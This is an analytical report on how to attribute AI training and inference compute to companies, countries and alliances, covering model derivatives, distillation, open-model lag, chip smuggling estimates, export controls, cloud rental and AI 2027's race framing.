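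Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from its base model, K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes this as a quarter of the pretraining, but in the quote Robinson refers to the compute spent on the final model. Composer 2.5 followed in May, built from the same K2.5 checkpoint, and Cursor attributes 85 per cent of its compute to further training. The table expresses compute in units of K2.5's training compute.

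| Model | From Kimi K2.5 | Added by Cursor | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | 1 | 5.7 | 6.7 |

Under the added-compute method, most of the training belongs to Cursor and would count as mainly American in a national total. Assigning all of it to the original developer would credit Moonshot instead. Adding up the lineages of K2.5 and the two Composer models gives 11.7 units. Actual compute was about 9.7 units if Cursor trained the two versions separately, or 6.7 if Composer 2.5 reused all the work on Composer 2.

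Both modifications are far above the EU's one-third threshold. If Composer counts as a general-purpose model, which is uncertain for one so specialised in code, Cursor would be its provider in the EU. Composer 2 would also exceed 10²⁵ FLOP if K2.5 took more than 2.5×10²⁴. The Commission's guidelines give a rough formula for such estimates:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula is for models that use all their parameters for every token, so K2.5's 32 billion active parameters are the better figure. With that figure, 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 13 trillion tokens. The Commission lists much smaller models trained on 36 trillion tokens, so Composer 2 could well be above the systemic-risk threshold.

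According to Moonshot's statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks, which hosts open models and provides reinforcement learning as a service. This compute counts toward Cursor's share if a dataset tracks users, and toward the share of Fireworks or whichever cloud company supplied it if the dataset tracks owners. Moonshot's share doesn't change in either case.

Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI instead of building on an open base. The new model is much larger and uses ten times as much total compute.

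### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student benefits from the teacher's training, but the developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, so distillation also works with closed models as long as the developer can obtain enough of their output.

The Commission's guidelines require a developer that builds on existing weights to count the compute used to train them, but a developer that distills a model need not count the compute used to train the teacher. Developers must count the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public, including any data they later discard. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

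Distillation can add much less to a developer's compute count than starting from the teacher's weights. Suppose a developer spends 1×10²⁴ FLOP training a student, and training the teacher took 3×10²⁴. If the student had started from the teacher's weights, its cumulative compute would be 4×10²⁴. With distillation, the developer counts its own 1×10²⁴ plus the compute used to generate the data. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so generating a trillion tokens from a teacher with 32 billion active parameters takes about 6.4×10²² FLOP. Even if the developer generates ten trillion tokens and keeps only one trillion, the total is 1.64×10²⁴, under half the figure for inherited weights.

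When a developer trains a student model on data from a closed teacher model, the teacher's developer or a cloud partner runs the chips that generate the data. A dataset that counts compute by user would normally record this as inference for the teacher's developer, although the student's developer gets the benefit. Researchers cannot correct estimates of compute use for this without knowing what customers do with the teacher's answers.

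The teacher and student can be the same model. When Cursor trained Composer 2.5, it inserted a short hint where the model could have done better and used the model's response to the hint as the teacher. Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's would count the same compute twice. The Commission's exclusion avoids this double counting, but it also leaves out the benefit a developer gets from using someone else's model as the teacher.

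### How far open models trail closed ones

Most estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones compare a new open model with the first closed model that scored at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this method in June and found that the open model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both scored about 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. By then, however, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60, so a lag of a few months can go with a wide gap in scores.

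Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, between January and May 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points. The change is too small to show that open models were falling further behind, but there is no sign that they were catching up.

The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

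Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depend on which scores an analyst extrapolates. In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in the Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. When Dborin repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months, which suggested that the trend in the index was misleading. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

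The gap can vary widely between tasks, as K3.1 Pro's results show. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October, fourth overall and 11 points above K3, with most of the improvement in coding and tasks that use software tools. In Moonshot's own comparison, it beat Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on a test of extended coding. On a set of scientific computing tasks, however, it scored 38 per cent, against 63 for Opus and 68 for Astra. These scores come from different testing conditions, but those are unlikely to explain differences of 25 and 30 points.

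An analyst studying diffusion should count an open-weight model from the date its weights are published, which may be later than its launch. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro as a paid service on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that it did publish them. Until it did, other companies could buy the model's outputs but could not run it on their own chips. None of these lag estimates can include unreleased models that labs use internally, so the actual lag behind the leading labs is probably longer.

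### Who runs open models

Large cloud companies, specialised hosts such as Fireworks, and ordinary businesses all run open models on their chips, but the total compute these models use is uncertain. Epoch AI lists them among the likely uses of the compute that the five largest American labs do not use, along with smaller developers and systems for images, biology and recommendations, but it doesn't estimate each one's share.

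Some open models run where outsiders can't easily observe them. In October 2026, Nvidia and Reflection AI released models that companies can run on their own servers. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* names Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft among Reflection's launch partners. The same model may therefore run on chips owned by a hyperscaler, a neocloud or a bank, and its developer often won't know how much compute users devote to it.

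Usage data from OpenRouter, a routing service, are a partial substitute. OpenRouter credits each request to the model's developer, so a request to Kimi counts for Moonshot even if an American host processes it. The data are a reasonable measure of which models customers choose, but not of whose chips run them. They also omit companies that deal directly with a host, as Cursor did with Fireworks, and companies that run models themselves.

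Counting derivative models ignores how much each one is used. A hobbyist's small adaptation and a commercial product that took several times the base model's compute each count as one. Counts that rely on published models would also miss Cursor's Composer, because Cursor keeps its weights private. The share of derivatives built on a model therefore indicates how many people experiment with it but gives little information about compute.

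### Whether compute shares still predict capability

If everyone can download a strong model, a company's compute share may be a poor measure of how capable its AI is. In May 2026, Cursor, which had never trained a large base model of its own, reported that Composer 2.5 scored 79.8 per cent on a public software-engineering benchmark, against 80.5 for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 77.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On another benchmark, Composer 2.5 trailed GPT-5.5 by 13 points. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5.

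The length of the lag supports this argument. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, or about 1.6-fold every four months. If compute alone determined capability, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 20 months behind. An open-model developer that had so little compute and trailed by only four months must have made up the difference in some other way, such as better methods, distillation or published research.

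The main reply is that a downloaded model still needs chips to run. Akimitsu's concentration figures suggest that chips remain the scarcer input. On the HHI, the use of models scores about 1,150, while the specialised memory in AI chips scores 4,174 and the advanced packaging that joins a chip to its memory scores 8,100. Open weights can add competitors among model developers without adding memory suppliers. Rental prices also suggest that chips are scarce. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the cost of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 per cent that year. It attributed the increase mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic, but companies that run open models pay for the same chips.

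New research also needs chips, because someone has to train the next base model before anyone can adapt it. Cursor, for example, came close to the leading coding models by starting from an open base model, but turned to SpaceXAI's chips when it wanted to train a much larger one. Epoch AI describes the growth of compute as the key physical trend behind progress at the frontier.

Publishing a model's weights weakens the link between a company's compute share and the quality of the best model it can use. It has much less effect on the link between compute and the amount of work the company can do, and can make that link clearer, because companies running the same model differ mainly in how many chips they have. For example, two companies can both download Kimi K3, but each copy needs 35 H100s, so a company with 35,000 H100s can run up to 1,000 copies, while one with 3,500 can run only 100.

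## Adding companies up into countries and alliances

Forecasters often turn company figures into national ones by counting each company's chips toward the country where it is headquartered. This works for a company whose chips and customers are all in one country, but badly for large cloud companies, which build data centres abroad and rent them to customers from third countries.

An analyst can assign a chip to a country in four ways:

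- The location test uses the country where the chip stands.
- The owner test uses the country where the chip's owner is based.
- The user test uses the country where the company running work on the chip is based.
- The cut-off test uses the country whose government can stop that work or block the supply of new chips, by law or by physical means.

Analysts also need to define "based." A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Singaporean if they go by where it is registered, but as Chinese if they go by its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain.

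### A hypothetical data centre in Malaysia

Suppose an American cloud company owns 100,000 H100e in Malaysia and rents them all to a Chinese AI developer. American companies designed the chips.

| Test | Country | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia | The chips stand there |
| Owner | United States | The cloud company has its headquarters there |
| User | China | The developer has its headquarters there |
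| Cut-off | Malaysia and the United States | Malaysia can close the site, and the United States can restrict its owner |

Two principles of international law explain the last row. A state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad. But Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that a legal claim does not guarantee control. Control depends on whether the state can enforce the claim, whether the company cooperates and what the governments have agreed.

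The United States also has power over the site because the chips were designed there, but this power takes effect more slowly. It could refuse export licences to stop the site from expanding or replacing old chips, but the installed chips would keep running. If a Malaysian company owned the site, the United States would lose its direct power over the operator and keep mainly its influence over future chip supply.

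China has the weakest position of the three governments. It could order the developer to leave, but it couldn't keep the site open if Malaysia or the United States wanted it closed. A forecaster who counts the 100,000 H100e as China's is therefore measuring what Chinese developers can do today, and shouldn't assume they would keep that capacity in a crisis.

One such site is only 0.6 per cent of the 16 million H100e operating worldwide at the end of 2025, but ten would move 6 per cent of that compute from one country's total to another's.

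### Studies of compute sovereignty

Many governments want data centres at home so that they depend less on foreign powers. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, distinguish three levels of independence: the territory where the data centre stands, the nationality of the cloud provider and the nationality of the company that makes the chips. The hypothetical site is in Malaysia, and its cloud provider and chipmaker are both American. None of the levels concerns the user, so the Chinese tenant doesn't appear.

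The study looks at public clouds, which anyone can rent. Cloud companies usually publish which chips they offer in each region but not how many they have there. A survey of their services can therefore show which countries host some AI compute, but it does not measure national shares well. The survey also leaves out private fleets such as Meta's.

Richardson and colleagues address the second level in more detail. They argue that earlier work, including a 2024 map of cloud GPUs by the same three researchers, tends to equate the country where a data centre stands with the country that controls it. To estimate how often the two differ, Richardson and colleagues used an AI search tool to find projects in 193 countries, reviewed the results by hand and recorded each site's operators, defined as companies that ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. By the time they stopped collecting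 data in the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | about 0% | 0% |
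| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects but about half of the investment, so a simple count of sites would badly understate their role. The paper combines the 48 per cent with an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

American reach = 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 76 per cent

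Using the 56 per cent for AI projects raises the result to 80 per cent.

Both figures are rough. If the projects with no identified operator split the same way as the others, American companies would operate 75 per cent of the foreign investment and the total would rise to 89 per cent. But the dataset has little information on China, where American operators are probably rare. Investment is also an imperfect measure of compute, because it includes land and buildings, and some of the projects may never open. About 12 per cent had already reported delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks.

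The 54 per cent figure is another weakness because it covers large data centres in general, and the United States has a larger share of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If American companies operate none of the compute in China and 56 per cent of the 18 per cent in other countries, the US government's reach is 82 per cent. This is close to the paper's figure for AI, but it rests on different assumptions about the American share and China.

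### China's share by location and ownership

In May 2025, Epoch AI put China at 15 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance and the United States at about three-quarters, counting clusters by location. The dataset covers only clusters that researchers could identify, and the US Federal Reserve (2026) advises treating its Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information is public.

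The compute forecast behind AI 2027, from April 2025, shows how much the choice between owners and users can matter. It estimated that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent owned 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024. Owners in the "rest of the world" had another 9 per cent. AI 2027 assigned half of that to Chinese users, because much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore and might be serving Chinese companies or on its way into China:

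China's share of use = 9 + (½ × 9) = 13.5, or about 14 per cent

No measurement supports the assumption that Chinese companies used half of the category. If they used a quarter, China's share would be about 11 per cent, and if they used three-quarters, it would be about 16 per cent. The rule also leaves out some rented compute. China's 14 per cent would not include the hypothetical Malaysian site, because its owner is American and so falls outside the "rest of the world".

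AI 2027's figures for China vary between passages. The summary gives China a roughly constant share of about 12 per cent, while a later passage has the share staying "at around 13%" until the end of 2027. Applying the half rule to the ownership shares projected for 2027 gives 10.5 per cent (8 per cent plus half of 5 per cent). The forecast also gives two figures for the portion of China's compute that went to developing advanced AI in late 2024, 20 per cent in one place and 40 per cent in another. Anyone who cites AI 2027 for China's share should therefore give the number, the passage and the test.

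More recent location figures come from customs records and estimates of domestic chip production. In October 2026, these gave China the share of about 10 per cent mentioned above, including the chips it makes itself. The older estimate of 15 per cent counted known clusters, while the newer one counts chips supplied since 2022, so the difference doesn't prove that China's share has fallen.

The evidence that the American share has grown is better. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that breaks the customs-based estimates down by year, puts the United States at 60 to 63 per cent of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China received 18 per cent of the chips but less than 10 per cent of the computing power. The average chip in China was therefore at most about half as powerful as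 the average chip elsewhere, and counting chips instead of computing power would make China's share look almost twice as large.

Counting compute by owner gives China a smaller share. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers. This includes Huawei's chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips that mainland companies bought through official channels. Epoch AI counts chips as Chinese if Chinese companies bought them, and points out that this doesn't mean the Chinese government owns them. Its main figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, and none of its ownership figures count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as China's.

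### Smuggled chips

A smuggled chip counts as Chinese on the location, owner and user tests once it is in China and used by a Chinese company, but smuggled chips are hard to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two approaches. One starts with chips that went missing outside China. Indictments and news investigations describe about 282,000 H100e, most of them in two cases. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI reduces these figures because some allegations may be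 false or exaggerated, then scales them up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. This gives a median of 530,000 H100e.

The second approach multiplies the likely number of sellers on China's black market by the number of chips each handles, which gives a median of 700,000 chips. The two results are reasonably close, but both are sensitive to things nobody can observe directly. The detection rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

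Adding the central smuggling estimate raises China's share of all chips sold from just over 5 per cent to between 8 and 9. The low and high estimates would raise it to about 7 and 13 per cent. Nvidia had already sold these chips to someone, so an analyst who adds them to China must subtract them from another owner, usually in the "other" category. The shares also depend on the version of the dataset, because Epoch AI added the smuggling estimates on 30 April 2026, two weeks after it removed about a million H100e that it had wrongly included in "other".

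Customs data can place smuggled chips in the wrong country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. If the $3.2 billion difference represents the same mix of servers as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e. An analyst who relied on Malaysia's records would count those chips in Malaysia.

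### Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad

Offshore rental raises China's share on the user test but not on the location or owner tests. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1 million H100e in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade-press report on the study, gives China's total as 4.6 million H100e in October 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. These totals include domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity. Rental would therefore grow from 22 to 32 per cent of the compute available to Chinese companies.

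If chip sales continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, the world total would have risen from 20 million H100e to about 39 million by the end of September 2026. China's share would then be 12 per cent by use, or 9 per cent without the rented compute. The 9 per cent figure is close to the location estimate from customs data.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower estimate of 2.8 million H100e (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), which also includes remote access. That would be 14 per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025, but a smaller share of any later total. ChinaTalk argues that the American government cannot know how China uses rented compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

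Another approach is to estimate how much compute is available to rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, then subtracts chips that went to China or to companies without a cloud business, and capacity reserved for American frontier labs. It concludes that about 9 million were available for rent. This is a ceiling for all customers combined, so China's rented compute must have been far lower. IFP's 1 million would be 11 per cent of that pool, which seems possible, although the pool has grown since.

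The table brings the estimates together. The figures with smuggling and rental added are calculations from the sources, as explained above.

| Source | Period | What counts as China's | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | End of 2024 | Compute owned by four large companies | 9% |
| AI 2027 | End of 2024 | Compute used by Chinese companies | 14% |
| Epoch AI, clusters | May 2025 | Known clusters in China | 15% |
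| Epoch AI, owners | End of 2025 | Chips bought through official channels | just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, owners and smuggling | End of 2025 | The same, plus smuggled chips | 8–9% |
| Epoch AI, imports | Since 2022 | Chips that ended up in China | about 10% |
| ServerNews, reporting IFP | October 2026 | Chips in China and rented abroad | about 12% |

The same Russian report gives the United States a roughly 16-fold advantage in compute for training AI, more than double the 72-to-10 ratio in the location data. Both figures can be right because a country may use much of its compute for inference and other work.

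China would depend heavily on other countries to replace or expand this compute. IFP expects American-designed chips to make up about 65 per cent of the compute available to China in 2027. Huawei is the main domestic alternative, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. China's position is therefore much weaker on a cut-off test for new supply than any share in the table suggests.

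### How export rules decide who is Chinese

American export controls rely on a legal test of nationality, which has changed several times. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. The rule divided the world into close allies, countries under American arms embargoes (such as China), and a large middle group that included Malaysia. It classified a buyer by where the buyer and its ultimate parent had their headquarters, so a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary still counted as Chinese.

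The rule also used compute shares directly. A trusted American cloud company could build abroad under a general authorisation if it kept at least half of its AI compute in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and allied countries combined. It could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country of the middle group. The owner of the hypothetical Malaysian site would therefore have needed a total fleet of at least 1.43 million H100e:

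100,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,430,000

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, shortly before companies would have had to comply. IT-Online reported that restrictions on particular chips, such as Nvidia's H20, took its place. The older controls on advanced chips stayed in force, and since October 2023 they have required a licence for sales to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even when the chips go to another country.

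*China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, claims that on 31 May 2026 BIS extended licensing to all buyers with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer is located. An analyst should look for an official text before relying on this date. The 2023 rules already took the ultimate parent into account, so the change may have been a clarification or a narrower extension than claimed.

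In January 2026, BIS began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Exporters must certify that the sale won't reduce the supply to American customers. The Institute for Progress estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, mostly H200s. An H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, so these exports could add nearly a million H100e and almost double what Chinese companies had acquired through official channels by the end of 2025. But permission to export doesn't guarantee delivery, and Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market and wasn't counting on revenue there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

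The two governments have also given Chinese buyers conflicting instructions. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese customers who order H200s must use them inside China, while Beijing has told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. A Chinese company that follows Beijing's instruction will have chips that count as Chinese by owner and user but not by location.

Rental remains the largest difference between the export rules and the user test. The Chinese developer in the hypothetical example would need a licence to buy 100,000 H100e for its own site in Malaysia, but it can generally rent the same chips from the American cloud company without one. As of April 2026, Epoch AI described such rental as generally permitted, provided the customer was not on a sanctions list and didn't use the chips for a prohibited purpose.

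Congress has considered closing this gap. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to chips much as it controls exports. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it also needs the Senate's approval. In October 2026, according to ServerNews, IFP was still calling for tighter limits on China's access to foreign clouds, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, warned that organisations barred from buying American hardware could still rent it. Two other bills, the GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, deal mainly with chip sales and would not settle whether a rented chip counts as an export. The first would give American customers priority, and the second would give Congress a say over exports to China.

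The legal definition helps an analyst decide which companies are Chinese, but it is much less useful for estimating how much compute they have.

### American-owned sites in Europe and the Gulf

American companies also own a lot of compute in allied and friendly countries. Epoch AI gives the five hyperscalers 71 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and CoreWeave and xAI add at least 6 points, so the American share by owner was at least 77 per cent. The yearly customs figures imply an American share by location of about 69 per cent at the same date, if the world's stock roughly tripled during 2025. The difference is about 1.6 million H100e, which is similar to OpenAI's whole fleet. It only roughly indicates how much American companies hold abroad, because the two datasets use different methods.

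Europe hosts many data centres run by American companies. Counting them as European is accurate for jobs, power demand and local legal authority, but the American companies decide which customers get the capacity, and the US government can make demands of those companies. Both the United States and China have laws that can require their companies to hand over data stored abroad. Access to data is a weaker power than the ability to shut down a training run or move chips to a different user, so the cut-off test should treat the two separately.

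The planned data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi is harder to assign to one country. G42, an Emirati company, is building it and will operate it with several American companies. The plan includes Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI. The site is in the UAE, but its main user will be American. The Emirati government could interrupt it through its local authority, and the US government could do so by restricting chip exports or acting through the American operators. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated very roughly that the full 1 GW would provide 2.5 million H100e, a planning figure for about 2029.

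French and Emirati investors are funding a planned 1 GW campus in France, and the main user listed is Mistral, a French AI developer. The campus would count as French by location and use, and partly Emirati by investment, but the plan relies on American chips. Its planned 500,000 chips would amount to about 1.3 million H100e if they are Nvidia GB200s.

Governments and companies often call projects like these "sovereign AI". Nvidia uses the term for compute projects that governments outside the United States support to advance their national interests, and such projects made up about 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025. According to Epoch AI, companies own most of these projects, and some of those companies are neoclouds that already appear elsewhere in ownership data. An analyst who adds a "sovereign" category to company totals may therefore count the same chips twice. The label is also weak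 evidence of national control. In Richardson and colleagues' dataset, companies from the host country operated only 11 per cent of the investment outside the United States and China.

### When to add allies together

An alliance total has to use the same test for every member. Suppose country A's companies own 10 million H100e, including 1 million in allied country B, and B's companies own another 0.5 million at home. The table gives the totals in millions of H100e.

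| Method | Country A | Country B | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location for both | 9.0 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Owner for both | 10.0 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Owner for A, location for B | 10.0 | 1.5 | 11.5 |

The last row counts 1 million H100e twice. This is the cloud double-counting problem at a national scale, and it can easily happen when someone adds an American ownership figure to European figures for domestic data centres. The first two methods agree here only because all the chips are located within the alliance and no outsider owns any of them. If A's companies also owned the 100,000 H100e in Malaysia, the owner total would rise to 10.6 million and the location total would not change.

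Whether it makes sense to add up allies' compute depends on what they have agreed to do together. If they enforce the same export rules, it makes sense to add up the compute and chip supply they could jointly deny to a rival. Adding their compute to estimate the largest model they could train requires a much stronger agreement, such as a treaty or contract that gives one project access to chips in several countries. Friendly relations are not enough, because American, French and Emirati companies may all use American chips while competing for customers, and their governments may disagree about who should get scarce capacity.

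Without a sharing agreement, an analyst should list allies separately and give their combined compute only as an upper limit. Even within one country, companies whose compute is added together would not necessarily work as a single national project. For sites abroad, the analyst should also state how much of the upper limit a non-member could shut down. If the Abu Dhabi cluster opened at 2.5 million H100e, an analyst could include it in the total compute used by an American-led alliance that excluded the United Arab Emirates, but not in the total that only members could shut down.

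## What the choice does to an analysis of the race

After settling how much compute each company has, a forecaster must still decide how many racers there are. Several companies may act as one because they have merged or a government has taken charge of them, or they may only appear as one because the forecaster has put them in a single row. The predicted race can differ greatly between these cases even when the chips are the same.

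### AI 2027's racers

AI 2027 lists the owners and users of compute separately. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle appear only as owners, while OpenAI and Anthropic appear as users. For Google, Meta and China, the user list also separates the part that develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the rest. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

The same company can rise on one list and fall on the other. In the forecast, Google's share of the world's compute by ownership falls from 21 per cent at the end of 2024 to 18 per cent at the end of 2027. Over the same period, the share of the world's compute that Google uses to develop AGI rises from 6 to 16 per cent, because that work grows from about 30 to 90 per cent of Google's fleet. The 90 per cent looks too high, because outside cloud customers had about a third of Google's operating chips at the end of 2025.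 To reach 90 per cent, Google would have to give those customers a much smaller part of its fleet.

AI 2027 uses OpenAI to illustrate the leading company. The share of the world's compute that OpenAI uses rises from 5 per cent at the end of 2024 to 20 per cent at the end of 2027, and the two or three largest developers each reach 15 to 20 per cent. The world's stock grows 2.25-fold a year and the leader's share about 1.5-fold, so the compute the leader uses grows about 3.4-fold a year. If compute were counted by ownership, the leader would have only about 6 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2027, because it would still rent most of what it used.

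The forecast was close for 2025. It predicted that the leader would have 9 per cent of 18 million H100e, or about 1.6 million, around the end of the year. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million, or 11 per cent of the operating total.

China's share of the world's compute stays at 12 to 13 per cent throughout, but its position in the race changes more than any other country's. The share it uses to develop AGI rises from 3 per cent of the world's compute (2 per cent in one passage) to 12 per cent, as Chinese companies move their chips from other work. The row for China also combines several companies. If four developers had split the 3 per cent equally in 2024, the share of the largest Chinese racer would rise 16-fold by 2027, from 0.75 to 12 per cent, although the row shows only a fourfold rise.

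The accompanying scenario describes how the companies become one. In mid-2026, the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research and makes companies share data, methods and chips with a fictional developer called DeepCent. Most new chips go to a single site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By August 2027, DeepCent uses almost all of China's compute. In AI 2027, China then has 10 per cent of the world's compute, all American companies have 70 per cent, and OpenBrain, the fictional American leader, has 20 per cent.

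Those shares support several descriptions of the race. For illustration, the third row of the table divides China's 10 per cent equally among four developers.

| Racers compared | Shares of world compute | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All American companies and all of China | 70% and 10% | 7 to 1 |
| OpenBrain and a unified China | 20% and 10% | 2 to 1 |
| OpenBrain and one of four Chinese developers | 20% and 2.5% | 8 to 1 |
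| OpenBrain with its rivals' data centres, and a unified China | 50% and 10% | 5 to 1 |

China is far behind if the analyst adds up the companies on each side, but only a factor of two behind if China has a single project and the United States has several. Unification helps because one project can put all its chips behind its best idea and needs to run each experiment only once. If four developers with 3 per cent each spend 1 point apiece on the same experiments, merging them frees 3 of the country's 12 points for other work. Unification doesn't close the gap completely, and in the scenario DeepCent still advances at half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute.

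The size of the Chinese project also varies between versions of AI 2027. A shorter summary says the central site has 10 per cent of the world's compute, about as much as a top American lab. In the full scenario, the site has only 40 per cent of China's compute in February 2027, or about 5 per cent of the world's.

Moonshot was still releasing models as a separate company in October 2026, so an analyst who counts China as one racer for that year is following the scenario's assumption and should say so.

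### An American national project

In the scenario, the US government has a contingency plan to raise OpenBrain's share of compute from 20 to 50 per cent. It would take data centres from the trailing companies under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry for national defence. Outside the scenario, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November 2024 a programme to develop AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project.

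Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated what such a programme could train. They assumed that the US government would start it, combine the private sector's AI compute and spend a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. Those peaks, 0.4 and 0.8 per cent, would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today. They also assumed political support and ample money, because they wanted to find the physical limits. They did not predict or recommend a project.

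Their first calculation takes three years of spending at Apollo's level, followed by a training run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds):

$244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2×10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.8 is the fraction of the money that buys hardware. The 1.3 is the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar, and 2.2×10¹⁰ is the number of 16-bit operations per second that a dollar spent on an H100 buys. The 2 converts this to 8-bit operations, and the 0.4 is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve.

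A second calculation, which extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers, estimates that the project would have 27 million H100e by the end of 2027 and could do a training run of about 3×10²⁹ FLOP. But at 40 per cent of peak 8-bit speed, 27 million H100e would complete only about 1.8×10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. That is closer to the study's headline figure of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, which is about 500 times the largest training run known at the time and 10,000 times GPT-4's. Berg and Ho conclude that a project could reach this scale about two years ahead of the existing trend.

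The supply of chips has since grown faster than the study's projection. American companies owned at least 77 per cent, or about 15 million, of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. If their holdings kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would have passed 27 million in the second half of 2026, more than a year ahead of that projection.

The power estimate is a weaker part of the study. Berg and Ho estimate that the fleet would need 7.4 GW, less than the 8.8 GW that new gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply. But 7.4 GW is about 270 watts per H100e, about half of the 550 watts that AI 2027 assumes for 2027. At 550 watts, the project would need about 15 GW. Their power assumptions include the 40 per cent utilisation, which may explain much of the difference, but a data centre must be able to supply its chips when they draw full power.

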